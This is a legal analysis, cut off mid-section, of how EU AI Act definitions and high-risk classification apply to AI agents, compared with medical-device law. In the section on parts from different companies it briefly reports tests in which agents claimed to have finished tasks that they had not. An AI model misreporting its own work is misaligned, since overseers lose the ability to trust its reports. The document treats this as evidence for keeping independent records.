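# How legal definitions of AI systems decide which AI agents escape oversight

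## The legal tests that decide whether an AI agent is overseen

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting as it goes through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment account. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page presents as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI, has no separate category for agents. Whoever builds or runs one has to work out from general definitions whether the Act applies, how heavy the duties are and which company carries them. Two agents that share a model and most of their code can end up in quite different places, because much depends on the use the provider has in mind. (The provider is, roughly, the company that puts the agent on the market under its own name.)

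The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. It divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level consists of a few banned practices, and the second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Providers of systems at the third level mainly have to be open about the use of AI, and the fourth level is a large remainder with no special duties. The demanding obligations, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, apply almost entirely to high-risk systems, so an agent one level down avoids nearly all of them.

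### What counts as an AI system

The EU took its definition of an "AI system" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. The OECD reasoned that governments' rules can work together across borders if they share a definition. Negotiators in the European Parliament agreed in March 2023 on wording that was effectively the OECD's, according to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*. OECD members approved a revised definition that November, partly to keep in step with lawmaking in the EU and Japan, and the OECD (2024) later published an explanatory memorandum. The final EU definition, in Article 3(1) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), closely matches the revised OECD text except on autonomy.

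| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | as OECD 2023 |
| How outputs arise | the system "makes" them | it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | as OECD 2023 |
| Kinds of output | predictions, recommendations, decisions | adds "content" | as OECD 2023 |
| What the outputs can influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | as OECD 2023 |
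| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | different systems vary in autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | absent | different systems vary in it | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

"Human-defined objectives" describes a route planner well but a language model poorly, because nobody programs in the model's objectives. The model acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from training on human feedback. The OECD gave this as one reason for changing the wording. Its other example was a self-driving system that is programmed to obey traffic rules and so serves an unstated objective of protecting lives. The new wording weakens the argument that an agent falls outside the definition because no human defined the intermediate goals it came up with.

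The OECD used "infers" in a fairly modest sense, to mean taking input from the environment and passing it through one or more models and algorithms to compute an output. An image recogniser does this when it turns pixels into a label. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers text and image generators, though it regarded content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It replaced "real" with "physical" because contrasting "real" with "virtual" implied that virtual environments are unreal, when they accept real actions and send back real input. An agent that acts only on other software, for example by cancelling orders or editing files, influences an environment in this sense.

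The OECD and EU definitions of an AI system treat autonomy differently. The OECD worried that "operate with varying levels" might describe a single system whose autonomy changes over time, so it rewrote the sentence to say that autonomy varies between systems. EU lawmakers kept the older phrase and moved it into the core of the definition. They also wrote that a system "may" adapt after deployment, which makes adaptiveness optional. They did not put "may" before autonomy, so a provider can argue that a system with no autonomy falls outside the Act.

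The lawmakers give their reasons in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law. *Recital 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, combines two conflicting aims, legal certainty and the flexibility to keep up with fast technical change. It treats the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI and excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". It also separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This distinction matters for agents because a user may set the objective, such as "fill this vacancy by Friday", but the intended purpose later determines how heavy the duties are.

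The wording drew much lobbying and still leaves many questions unanswered, as Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) noted. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) address some of these questions but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

### How an agent fits the definition

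*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins its legal analysis with the example of a small vending machine that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run in the company's office in 2025. Claude's job was to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit.

A language model only turns text into more text, so to run a shop it also needs tools and scaffolding, the ordinary software around the model. In a typical agent, the scaffolding sends the model its instructions, a list of the tools it may use and a record of what has happened so far. The model's reply can include a structured request to use a tool, such as one that orders more drinks. The scaffolding reads the request, checks that the agent has permission, runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task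 is complete or some limit stops it. Giving the same model different tools or permissions creates a different agent.

The shop lost money. The agent kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's office, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that no single wrong output explains the result. The problems built up over many actions, which fits poorly with a law that regulates models and systems as products with known properties.

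The European Commission says on its page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". It reasons that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can competently perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many systems. An agent will also usually have some form of interface, and a model together with an interface makes an AI system. The Act's rules for models and its rules for systems therefore both apply. For example, an agent that interacts with people has been subject to transparency rules since 2 August 2026, and the underlying model's autonomy or tool use can count towards classing that model as a systemic risk, which gives its provider further duties.

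The Commission writes "typically" because "AI agent" has no legal definition and people use the term for different kinds of software. It also calls its regulatory thinking on agents preliminary. Its answer places agents under the Act but doesn't settle which of the Act's duties apply to them. The vending machine agent is an AI system on almost any reading, but running a snack shop is not a high-risk use, so the duties for high-risk systems don't apply. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise conclude that most agents are AI systems and that many may not be high-risk.

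### The order of the tests

Anyone classifying an agent has five questions to answer. They are best taken in this order, because each answer limits the ones after it.

1. Which parts form the system? The model, the scaffolding, the tools and any helper agents might make up one system or several.
2. Is that system an AI system? This is the test of autonomy and inference in Article 3(1).
3. What is its intended purpose? The provider's own documents are the main evidence, and the purpose decides whether the system can be high-risk.
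4. Does an exception for human decision-making apply? Some rules treat software more lightly if it only prepares or supports a decision that a person makes.
5. Who is responsible? The Act puts duties on the provider and on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, and one company can be both.

Suppose a firm sells a recruitment agent that reads applications, ranks them and writes to the candidates. If the firm treats the whole agent as one system, its purpose is plainly to select people for jobs. If it treats each step as a separate system, the part that extracts dates and job titles from CVs looks like clerical help, and the firm can claim a human-decision exception for it. Dividing the agent this way partly settles the question of purpose in the firm's favour.

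The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) in May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February, and accepted public comments until 23 June. A summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists the general criteria as the definition, the intended purpose, the provider's documentation, human involvement, complex or agentic systems, and the exception for listed uses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that, under the draft, a human in the loop does not by itself change a system's classification, because human involvement cannot alter the purpose for which the provider offers the system. Providers of high-risk systems must arrange human oversight, but it helps a provider avoid high-risk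 status only where the facts fit the wording of an exception.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk. One route is through the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover particular kinds of goods, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk on this route if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by those laws, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of one. Second, the product must be required to undergo third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks whether it meets legal requirements. The Commission's example is an AI component in robot-assisted surgery.

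*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. Lawmakers were concerned that the old definition of "safety component" covered more systems than the risk justified. A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only provides convenience, automation or better performance does not qualify. But the definition still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a provider cannot avoid it by calling its software "automation" if a malfunction could injure somebody.

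The other route to high-risk status is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, and the administration of justice. A system that its provider intends for a listed use is high-risk unless it qualifies for an exception for systems that do not materially influence the decision, which this report calls the Article 6(3) filter. This route does not require a physical product, and it is the one that matters for office agents.

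Neither route applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products a year later. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one high-risk standard by October 2026. Many member states were also slow to set up their authorities.

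A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start must comply only once its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Because the rules have been delayed, a recruitment agent that goes on sale in 2027 could stay outside them for years. How long will depend on whether swapping in a newer model, which agent providers do often, counts as a significant design change.

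### Why medical software is a useful comparison

Rules that do not yet apply have produced no rulings, but medical software has a much longer regulatory record. The Commission issued guidance on stand-alone medical software in 2012, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on mobile medical apps in 2013. Software makers have been arguing with regulators about purpose, function and human review ever since.

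Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A general-purpose spreadsheet does not become a device because a hospital uses it. For devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to make these assessments) generally has to assess the device or its maker before the device can carry the CE mark and go on sale. The manufacturer must keep monitoring the device after it goes on sale. US law, with the FDA as regulator, also starts from intended use. In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians recommendations about a patient, from device law. A central condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

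Much of this vocabulary recurs in the AI Act: intended purpose, conformity assessment, notified body, CE marking, post-market monitoring. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that EU lawmakers modelled the Act's assessment regime on existing product-safety legislation. Medical devices are in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so AI software that needs a notified body's approval as a device is also high-risk under the Act. In July 2026 lawmakers moved machinery to Section B, which means machinery law will contain the AI requirements for those products, but they left the medical device regulations in Section A.

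An agent's provider may argue that its product merely organises information, is a general tool, or leaves the decision to a professional. Regulators of medical software have already considered these arguments, and their past decisions show which versions they accepted.

Medical device law is a limited guide, though, because it has no test of technique. Even a simple dosing formula can be a medical device once someone turns it into software for treating patients. Medical disputes therefore offer little guidance on inference, the central test in the AI Act's definition. A device's purpose is also easier to establish than an agent's, because a device usually does one thing, while a user can redirect an agent with a sentence. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes systems have clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles, and that these assumptions become less reliable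 for agents.

The people who review an AI system's output also differ between medicine and hiring. A clinician has years of training and a professional duty to the patient, while a recruiter who approves an agent's shortlist may lack both the expertise and the time to question it. Medical device law focuses on health and safety, where failures tend to cause injuries. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and violations of these can be harder to notice because a rejected applicant may never learn that an agent ranked the applications.

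The last difference concerns independent checks. Of the uses listed in Annex III, the new codes for notified bodies in Regulation 2026/1744 cover only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. For hiring or credit, providers assess their own systems. Device makers' experience with notified bodies therefore applies to agents inside regulated products and to hardly any others.

### Four ways to escape oversight

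An agent can escape oversight in four ways, which have different remedies. A better definition, for example, does not help an authority that has too few inspectors. Not every escape is an abuse, since lawmakers meant to leave some machines, such as vending machines, outside oversight.

An agent avoids the most oversight if it falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. Software that only executes rules written by people is not an AI system, so the Act's bans, transparency duties and high-risk rules do not apply to it, though other law, such as data protection, still does. It is hard to argue that an agent falls outside the definition when a language model chooses its next action. The argument is more plausible for a fixed workflow in which a model does one small job, but the outcome then depends on what counts as part of the system.

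Agents are likely to fall into a lighter tier far more often than they fall outside the definition of an AI system. A provider seeking the lighter tier accepts that its agent is an AI system but argues that the agent's purpose is not on the list of high-risk uses, or that an exception applies. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the provider's own description is enough to keep an agent out of the high-risk category, or whether authorities may consider how people actually use it. They see a risk that agents with serious effects on people will escape the Act's core obligations.

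An agent may also have no responsible party, or none that anyone can readily identify. The Act puts duties on people and organisations in defined roles. An employee might build an agent from one company's model, scaffolding that volunteers published for free and tools from several other suppliers. Each contributor can say that another is responsible, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe as a problem of "many hands". Someone using an agent for purely personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act. Often the law does assign the role of provider to somebody in the chain, but they don't know they hold it.

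Finally, the law can cover an agent without anyone checking it. A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) filter must document its assessment, register the system, and hand over the assessment if a national authority requests it, but no authority is required to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that many authorities will be equipped to judge these assessments, since supervising agents takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions that governments are struggling to provide.

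## Deciding which parts of an agent count as one system

The definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act doesn't specify where one AI system ends and the next begins, so it doesn't settle whether a recruitment agent is one hiring system or several clerical tools. Whoever classifies the agent has to draw that boundary first, and has to base it on something other than the classification they want.

### Listing what the agent does

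Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the foundational task for an agent's provider is an exhaustive inventory of the actions the agent can take in the outside world, the data it can read or create, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it can affect. They rank this above classifying the agent's architecture because architecture is a poor guide to which laws apply. For example, an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties, even though the two may be technically identical.

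They ask four questions about each tool. Does it process personal data? Does it connect to a physical product that collects data? Does it publish or moderate content on an online platform? Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance? Each "yes" points to another EU law that applies alongside the AI Act.

Nannini and colleagues recommend a compliance sequence that puts the inventory at Step 9, after the provider has counted its systems at Step 0 and classified them at Step 2. The inventory would be more useful at the start. In their Step 0 example, a coordinating agent delegates to three helpers, one each for retrieval, writing code and drafting email. They say this could be one system or four, depending on whether the helpers reach the market independently or work only as internal components. Nobody can tell which without knowing what each helper does and where its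 output goes.

For the recruitment agent, a short inventory might look like this:

| Action | Data in and out | Connected system | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts dates and job titles | CVs in; a structured profile out | applicant database | all applicants |
| Ranks applicants | profiles and job description in; ordered list out | applicant database | all applicants |
| Books interviews | recruiter's shortlist and calendars in; appointments out | calendar | shortlisted applicants, interviewers |
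| Writes to applicants | recruiter's decisions in; emails out | email account | all applicants |

The data column is the most useful for drawing a boundary. The ranking depends on the profiles, so a mistake in extracting someone's employment dates can push that person down the list. The interview booking depends on a shortlist that a recruiter has already chosen, and the ranking uses no data from the booking.

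An inventory should record what the agent's permissions allow, which may be more than its instructions mention. Nannini and colleagues point out that telling a model not to delete files doesn't guarantee that it won't. An agent that summarises email needs only to read the inbox. If its connection to the mail server also lets it send and delete messages, the inventory should list both actions, along with everyone who might receive a message.

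### The Commission's whole-system rule

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bars providers from classifying a hiring agent in pieces. When several AI systems form part of a more complex one and their "combined intended purpose or joint outputs" materially influence a decision about an individual, the provider must treat the combination as a single AI system for high-risk classification. If the components are configured for a use listed in Annex III, the whole is high-risk. A module that would qualify for the Article 6(3) filter by itself loses the exemption if the overall system influences key aspects of the decision. The Commission says the aim is to prevent circumvention "by system design".

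The paragraph's one sentence on agents extends the principle to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions or components "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose".

That condition limits the rule more than its opening suggests. Joint outputs may be enough to merge the parts into one system, but merging them doesn't make the result high-risk. Under paragraph 77, a system can be high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. The rule is therefore strong against a provider that has split a hiring product into parts, but much weaker when no provider intended its product for hiring.

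The carve-out in paragraph 76 has two parts with different consequences. Strictly procedural or preparatory functions linked to a high-risk system can still use the Article 6(3) filter if they are "genuinely separable" and do not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence an individual case, but their provider must still document its assessment and register. Components that are genuinely separable, are put into service independently and do not contribute to a high-risk purpose fall outside the high-risk rules, so they need no exemption. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary, treats both parts as one "limited carve-out". That reading is safe for a cautious client, but it obscures the fact that the rules treat components more lightly if they were never part of the high-risk system.

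Under these paragraphs, the recruitment agent's extraction step stays inside the system boundary because it feeds the ranking. The booking step is arguably separable if it only finds free slots for people a recruiter has picked. That argument would fail if the step offered earlier slots to stronger candidates, and Nannini and colleagues consider scheduling interviews by applicants' attributes to be a listed employment use in itself.

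A module that writes job descriptions is harder to classify. Freshfields reports that the Commission treats drafting a job description from a recruiter's inputs as a narrow procedural task, which qualifies for the filter. Inside an agent, however, the ranking step may score every CV against the description the drafting step has just written, so a stray requirement for "ten years' experience" would determine who gets an interview. The same drafting tool then shapes the outcome and is no longer separable from the rest of the agent.

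The Commission does not define "genuinely separable" in paragraph 76. One practical check is to remove a component, or feed it altered data, and see whether the ranking changes. Many agents will do badly on this check because every tool's result goes into the record the scaffolding sends back to the model, so even a calendar lookup can affect what the model does later. A provider that wants to rely on the carve-out should keep the separable function's output out of that record, or at least out of the part the ranking step can read.

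Providers have reasonable grounds for wanting a narrower rule. Taken literally, "joint outputs" could cover a spelling corrector or translation service used upstream of a decision, and its maker would lose an exemption that lawmakers deliberately created. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported complaints from business groups that the draft leaves legal uncertainty and could put too many systems in the high-risk category, including general-purpose AI. A provider could also argue that Article 6(3) grants the exemption to an "AI system", and that the Commission, not the legislature, came up with merging several systems before applying it. But without some rule for combining systems, a provider could get almost any hiring product exempted by splitting it into small enough parts. The Court of Justice has not yet had a case on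 this, but it would probably be reluctant to read the Act in a way that makes avoidance so easy.

The draft text of paragraphs 75 and 76 could still change, as no final version appears to have been published by early December 2026. The comment period was extended from 23 June to 23 July 2026, and the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, in its guide *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, expected a final version by the end of the year. In paragraph 5, the European Commission promised to consult further with the AI Board, where member states are represented, and to gather more stakeholder feedback before adopting the guidelines. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, but Freshfields expects them to shape what companies do and what supervisors look for.

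### Medical software, module by module

Medical device law assesses each function separately, so it can regulate part of a program without regulating the rest. The leading case is *Snitem*, C-329/16, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2017 after a French medical technology association and Philips France challenged national certification rules for prescribing software. The court held that software of this kind can be a medical device. It also held that when a program mixes medical functions with others, only the modules that meet the definition of a medical device, or that are accessories to one, fall under device law and need the CE mark. The manufacturer has to identify those modules.

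The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, through which national authorities agree common guidance, takes the same approach in its software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, revised in 2025. Manufacturers draw the boundaries between modules according to intended use and must identify the interfaces. But if the manufacturer intends a device module to work with other modules or equipment, the whole combination, including the connection, must be safe and must not impair the module's performance.

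US medical device law reaches a similar result through different rules. The 2016 legislation that removed some clinical software from device law also bars the FDA from regulating a non-device function merely because it shares a product with a device function. When the FDA reviews the device function, however, it may assess the other function's effect on it. In 2020 guidance, the agency asks manufacturers to determine whether the other function could make the device function less safe or less effective, and to account for that in their application.

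Dividing a product like this has advantages. A hospital information system may handle invoices, appointments, bed allocation and drug doses. If device law covered all of it, a change to the invoice template would have to go through the manufacturer's controls for medical devices, without making any patient safer. Manufacturers would probably update the harmless parts less often or leave out the medical function.

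The modular approach can miss harm that two modules cause together even though each works correctly. Suppose the records module stores a patient's weight as 154, meaning pounds, and the dosing module reads 154 as kilograms. The patient gets more than twice the right dose. Testing either module alone would not reveal the error, because it exists only in the connection between them. The EU's requirement for safe combinations is meant to catch this kind of mistake, but it applies only if the manufacturer intended the combination.

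The same problem is worse for chains of agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that a coordinating agent's impact assessment may omit people affected by a helper agent, because the coordinator's stated purpose doesn't describe the helper's specific actions. They add that the AI Act requires each provider of a high-risk system to manage risks but gives no method for combining those assessments across a chain of several providers.

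### A certified dose calculator inside a general agent

Suppose a company sells a drug-dose calculator that carries the CE mark. A clinician enters the drug, the patient's weight and a measure of kidney function, and a fixed formula returns a dose. A hospital uses both this calculator and a general office agent from another company, and someone in its IT department connects the calculator to the agent as a tool.

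A doctor asks the agent to prepare an order for a drug given at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. The agent searches the patient's record and finds two weights: 82 kg on admission, when the patient was retaining a lot of fluid, and 68 kg this morning. It passes the admission weight to the calculator, which works as its maker certified and returns 410 mg. The current weight would have given 340 mg, so the draft order is about a fifth too high.

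The assessment behind the CE mark covered the formula, the limits on what users can enter and the screen on which they enter it. It assumed a clinician who would know which weight to use. The agent has taken over that choice, and whether anyone has assessed how well it chooses depends on the approach:

| Approach | The calculator | The agent's choice of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| EU device rules, if the calculator's maker intends agents to use it | covered | the calculator's maker must make the combination safe |
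| EU device rules, if the maker does not intend this | covered | nobody, unless the agent is itself a medical device |
| US policy on products with several functions | covered if it is a device | the FDA may consider the agent's effect if both belong to one product |
| The AI Act's whole-system rule, for uses listed in Annex III | inside the boundary as a component | the provider of the combined system |

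In the EU, much depends on what the two companies have said about their products. A calculator maker that publishes and advertises a connection for agents will struggle to deny that it intended the two to be used together. Similarly, if the agent's provider markets it for preparing medication orders, the agent has a medical purpose of its own, and the provider must get it assessed, including how it chooses inputs. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs assessment by a notified body, so the agent would also be high-risk under the AI Act through the product route.

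Neither company in the example has done this. The calculator's maker intended it for clinicians, the agent's provider sells an office assistant, and the hospital connected the two. The hospital may therefore have taken on a provider's or manufacturer's duties under rules such as Article 25 of the AI Act, but it is unlikely to have tested how the agent picks a weight. US policy doesn't fill the gap either, because it addresses single products with several functions, and these are two products from two companies.

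The whole-system rule would make the choice of inputs part of the system that somebody has to assess, which seems right. But the Commission set out the rule for the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include emergency triage but not calculating a dose for a patient on a ward. If a provider offered an agent that calls a certified severity score to rank patients arriving at an emergency department, paragraph 75 would support treating the agent, the score and the choice of inputs as one high-risk system. For the dosing agent, the answer still depends on whether device law treats the agent as a device.

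Paragraph 75 also has a small drafting problem, because it opens with "several AI systems" and a calculator that runs a fixed formula is probably not an AI system. The sensible reading is that ordinary software an agent calls is a component of the agent, like its database connection. Otherwise, a provider could shrink its system by moving steps from the model into conventional code, even though the patient or applicant would receive the same decision.

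### Parts from different companies

Paragraph 75 is easiest to apply when one company has split its own product, but it is less clear whose plan counts when the parts come from several companies. The European Commission refers to components "configured as intended to be used" for a listed use, but does not say who must have configured them. According to a footnote in its general principles, it is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, which may answer this.

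If someone chooses an agent's parts in advance, the difficulty is mostly practical, because the builder knows what the parts are and which suppliers to ask for information. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* warns builders that a model provider's compliance work does not cover the agent, and that they need enough information from model and tool suppliers to test the full system. Article 25(4) of the Act helps by requiring written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. A small builder may still have little leverage over a large model company.

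Some agents find their own tools by searching an online registry in which each tool has a written description. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, the scaffolding connects to it, and the result enters the agent's record a few seconds later. The tool's operator may not know that an AI agent is using it. Nannini and colleagues note that these operators are neither model providers nor system providers under the EU AI Act, so they fall almost entirely outside its categories. An agreement under Article 25(4) depends on a relationship that the agent's provider and the tool's operator do not yet have. The provider's duty to monitor its product after sale includes analysing how it interacts with other AI systems, but nothing in the Act compels a tool operator to cooperate.

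The legal commentator L. Jones coined the term "agentic tool sovereignty" for this problem in a 2025 article on the *European Law Blog*. Donnelly reports in *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break* that Jones concluded the Act's compliance framework is "structurally inadequate" for agents that call third-party tools across jurisdictions on their own. According to Nannini and colleagues, Jones argues that existing law ties control to territory and to where data is stored, but that control over agents would have to be tied to what the software does while running. For example, a provider can keep all its servers in the EU and still not know which country a candidate's CV was sent to, because the agent chose the service that processed it.

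Donnelly, who writes for the compliance-software company Enzai, is less pessimistic about the Act as a whole but sees a dilemma when agents use new tools. Under Article 3(23), a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment. If every call to an unfamiliar tool is a substantial modification, the provider must reassess the agent constantly, which Donnelly calls "plainly absurd". If such calls never count, an agent's risks can change a great deal without anyone having to reassess it.

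The dilemma is less stark than that, because Article 3(23) has two conditions. The provider must not have foreseen the change in its original assessment, and the change must either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. If a hiring agent finds a new service for looking up time zones, the change meets the first condition but almost certainly not the second. If it finds a service that scores applicants' personalities from their social media posts, the change probably meets both. The definition separates these cases, but somebody has to apply it, and a person has no time to do so when an agent connects to a tool within seconds.

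The most workable answer so far is a closed list of tools. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's choice among tools in a documented catalogue is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented that behaviour. This argument does not cover tools from outside the catalogue. A provider can enforce the limit in the scaffolding by blocking connections to any unlisted tool until a person has approved it.

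A provider can't fully test an agent even when its list of tools is closed. An agent with k tools and n steps can make up to k^n sequences of calls, so 10 tools and six steps allow a million sequences, and adding one tool raises that to about 1.77 million. Most of these sequences are pointless and the agent will never use them, but the provider still has to argue from samples and from limits on what each tool can do, and an open registry removes those limits.

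Providers will object that a closed list of tools makes agents much less useful, because they can't find the right tool for an unexpected problem. That objection seems reasonable for a shopping or research assistant, and the high-risk rules don't apply to those agents anyway. It is weaker in hiring or credit, where the job is predictable enough for a provider to know which tools the agent needs.

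Agents that choose tools at run time usually do not escape classification, because a provider must classify its system before putting it on the market. An agent sold for recruitment is high-risk whichever tools it later finds, though the tools themselves escape assessment. The whole-system rule fails when none of the parts has a high-risk purpose. For example, a manager asks a general office agent to find the best five people for a vacancy. The agent finds a general text-comparison service, uses it to score each CV against the job advert, and returns five names. Together the two products have done what Annex III describes. But if both companies have credibly excluded hiring from their products' intended purpose, the combination serves no "intended high-risk purpose", because only the manager intended to select job applicants.

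It may be hard to establish afterwards which parts were involved. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers keep dated snapshots of an agent's tool catalogue, memory and permissions, along with independent records of what it did. The agent's own account is not enough, because in tests by Shapira and colleagues, which they cite, agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. An applicant might challenge a rejection six months after the system's parts had worked together for a few minutes. Without those records, neither the employer nor an authority could say what the system consisted of.

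## Testing for autonomy and inference

After deciding which parts belong to one system, the provider has to determine whether it is an AI system. This is easy for most agents. The difficult cases are older statistical models, which banks have argued about since before the Act was final, and programs that an agent writes and then leaves to run on their own.

### What the seven elements exclude

The European Commission's guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, divide Article 3(1) into seven elements, most of which exclude almost nothing.

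| Element | The Commission's reading | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | runs on hardware and software, including quantum or biological computers | work that people do without a computer |
| Autonomy | some independence from human involvement | tools that people operate manually throughout |
| Adaptiveness | may learn after deployment | nothing, because it is optional |
| Objectives | has explicit or implicit goals | practically nothing |
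| Inference | works out how to generate outputs, through machine learning or logic-based techniques | software that only executes people's rules, and four groups of simple systems |
| Outputs | produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | practically nothing |
| Influence | its outputs can affect physical or virtual environments | practically nothing |

Villalobos-Quesada notes in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (2026) that spell checkers, tax calculators and appointment schedulers that run entirely on human-defined rules all satisfy the definition's elements on machines, objectives, outputs and influence. Only the autonomy and inference elements are therefore left to separate AI from other software.

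The Commission treats a system as having some autonomy unless people operate it manually from start to finish, so the argument that a system has none will hardly ever succeed. Software that generates its output by itself qualifies even if a person types in every input. An agent that must ask permission before each action also qualifies, because it works out the action before anyone approves it, though the approval may matter later for exceptions that depend on human decision-making. Villalobos-Quesada finds it difficult to identify software that would fail this test, since every program does something automatically.

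Adaptiveness means a system keeps learning while in use, so it may later respond differently to the same input. This element is optional, so a provider cannot exempt its model from the Act by showing that it has stopped learning. Requiring adaptiveness would have excluded many language models, since developers usually fix a model's parameters before release.

### Inference and rules written by people

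Recital 12 describes inference both as the process of obtaining outputs and as a capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. The Commission associates obtaining outputs mainly with using a system, and deriving models mainly with building it. It adds that an element of the definition need not be present in both phases.

Developers can build a spam filter by giving a learning algorithm many emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. The algorithm finds patterns that separate the two. The finished filter may never change again, but it is an AI system because a machine derived those patterns from data.

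The Commission also counts logic- and knowledge-based techniques as AI. One of its examples is an early expert system for medical diagnosis. Doctors supply the rules, and a program called an inference engine combines them to draw conclusions about a patient. Counting this system as AI is hard to reconcile with the recital's exclusion of "rules defined solely by natural persons", since people wrote every rule in it. Data Protection Report concluded that the guidelines seem to exclude basic rules and include complex ones, whoever wrote them.

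The two can be reconciled. In a conventional program, people write the rules and fix the order in which the computer applies them. In an expert system, the engine works out which rules to combine for each case, so it infers *how* to reach the output. The distinction is thin, though, because a programmer could rewrite a small set of medical rules as nested if-then statements and get identical answers.

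### The four excluded groups

The Commission describes four groups of systems that it says can infer "in a narrow manner" but fall outside the definition because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output.

| Group | Reason for exclusion | The Commission's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimisation | speeds up or approximates an established method | machine learning that approximates cloud physics in a weather simulation; software that allocates satellite bandwidth |
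| Basic data processing | follows fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage | database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards |
| Classical heuristics | applies predefined rules of thumb and does not learn from data | a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a fixed formula |
| Simple prediction | performs no better than a basic statistical rule | using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's |

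The guidelines exclude basic data processing because of how it works, but exclude a simple predictor because of how well it performs, even if it technically uses machine learning. The chess example conflicts with another part of the guidelines, which lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that enable inference.

An agent's provider is most likely to argue that its system belongs to the optimisation group. The Commission limits this group to adjustments that improve a system's computational performance rather than change its decision-making model. A company whose agent reorders warehouse stock might say that the agent only optimises an established process, as the satellite software does. But an agent that drops one supplier and negotiates with another is doing much more than speeding up a calculation.

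### The dispute over logistic regression

Logistic regression is a statistical method that many lenders use to estimate whether a borrower will default. An analyst chooses some factors, such as income and past late payments, and a computer uses old loans to find the weight of each one. The model then converts the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here the x values describe the borrower, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. Lenders often turn the result into a scorecard that adds or subtracts points for each fact about an applicant.

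The definition has unusually large consequences for credit scoring because Annex III lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness. A lender's scorecard will normally be subject to the full high-risk duties if it is an AI system, but the Act doesn't apply to it at all if it isn't.

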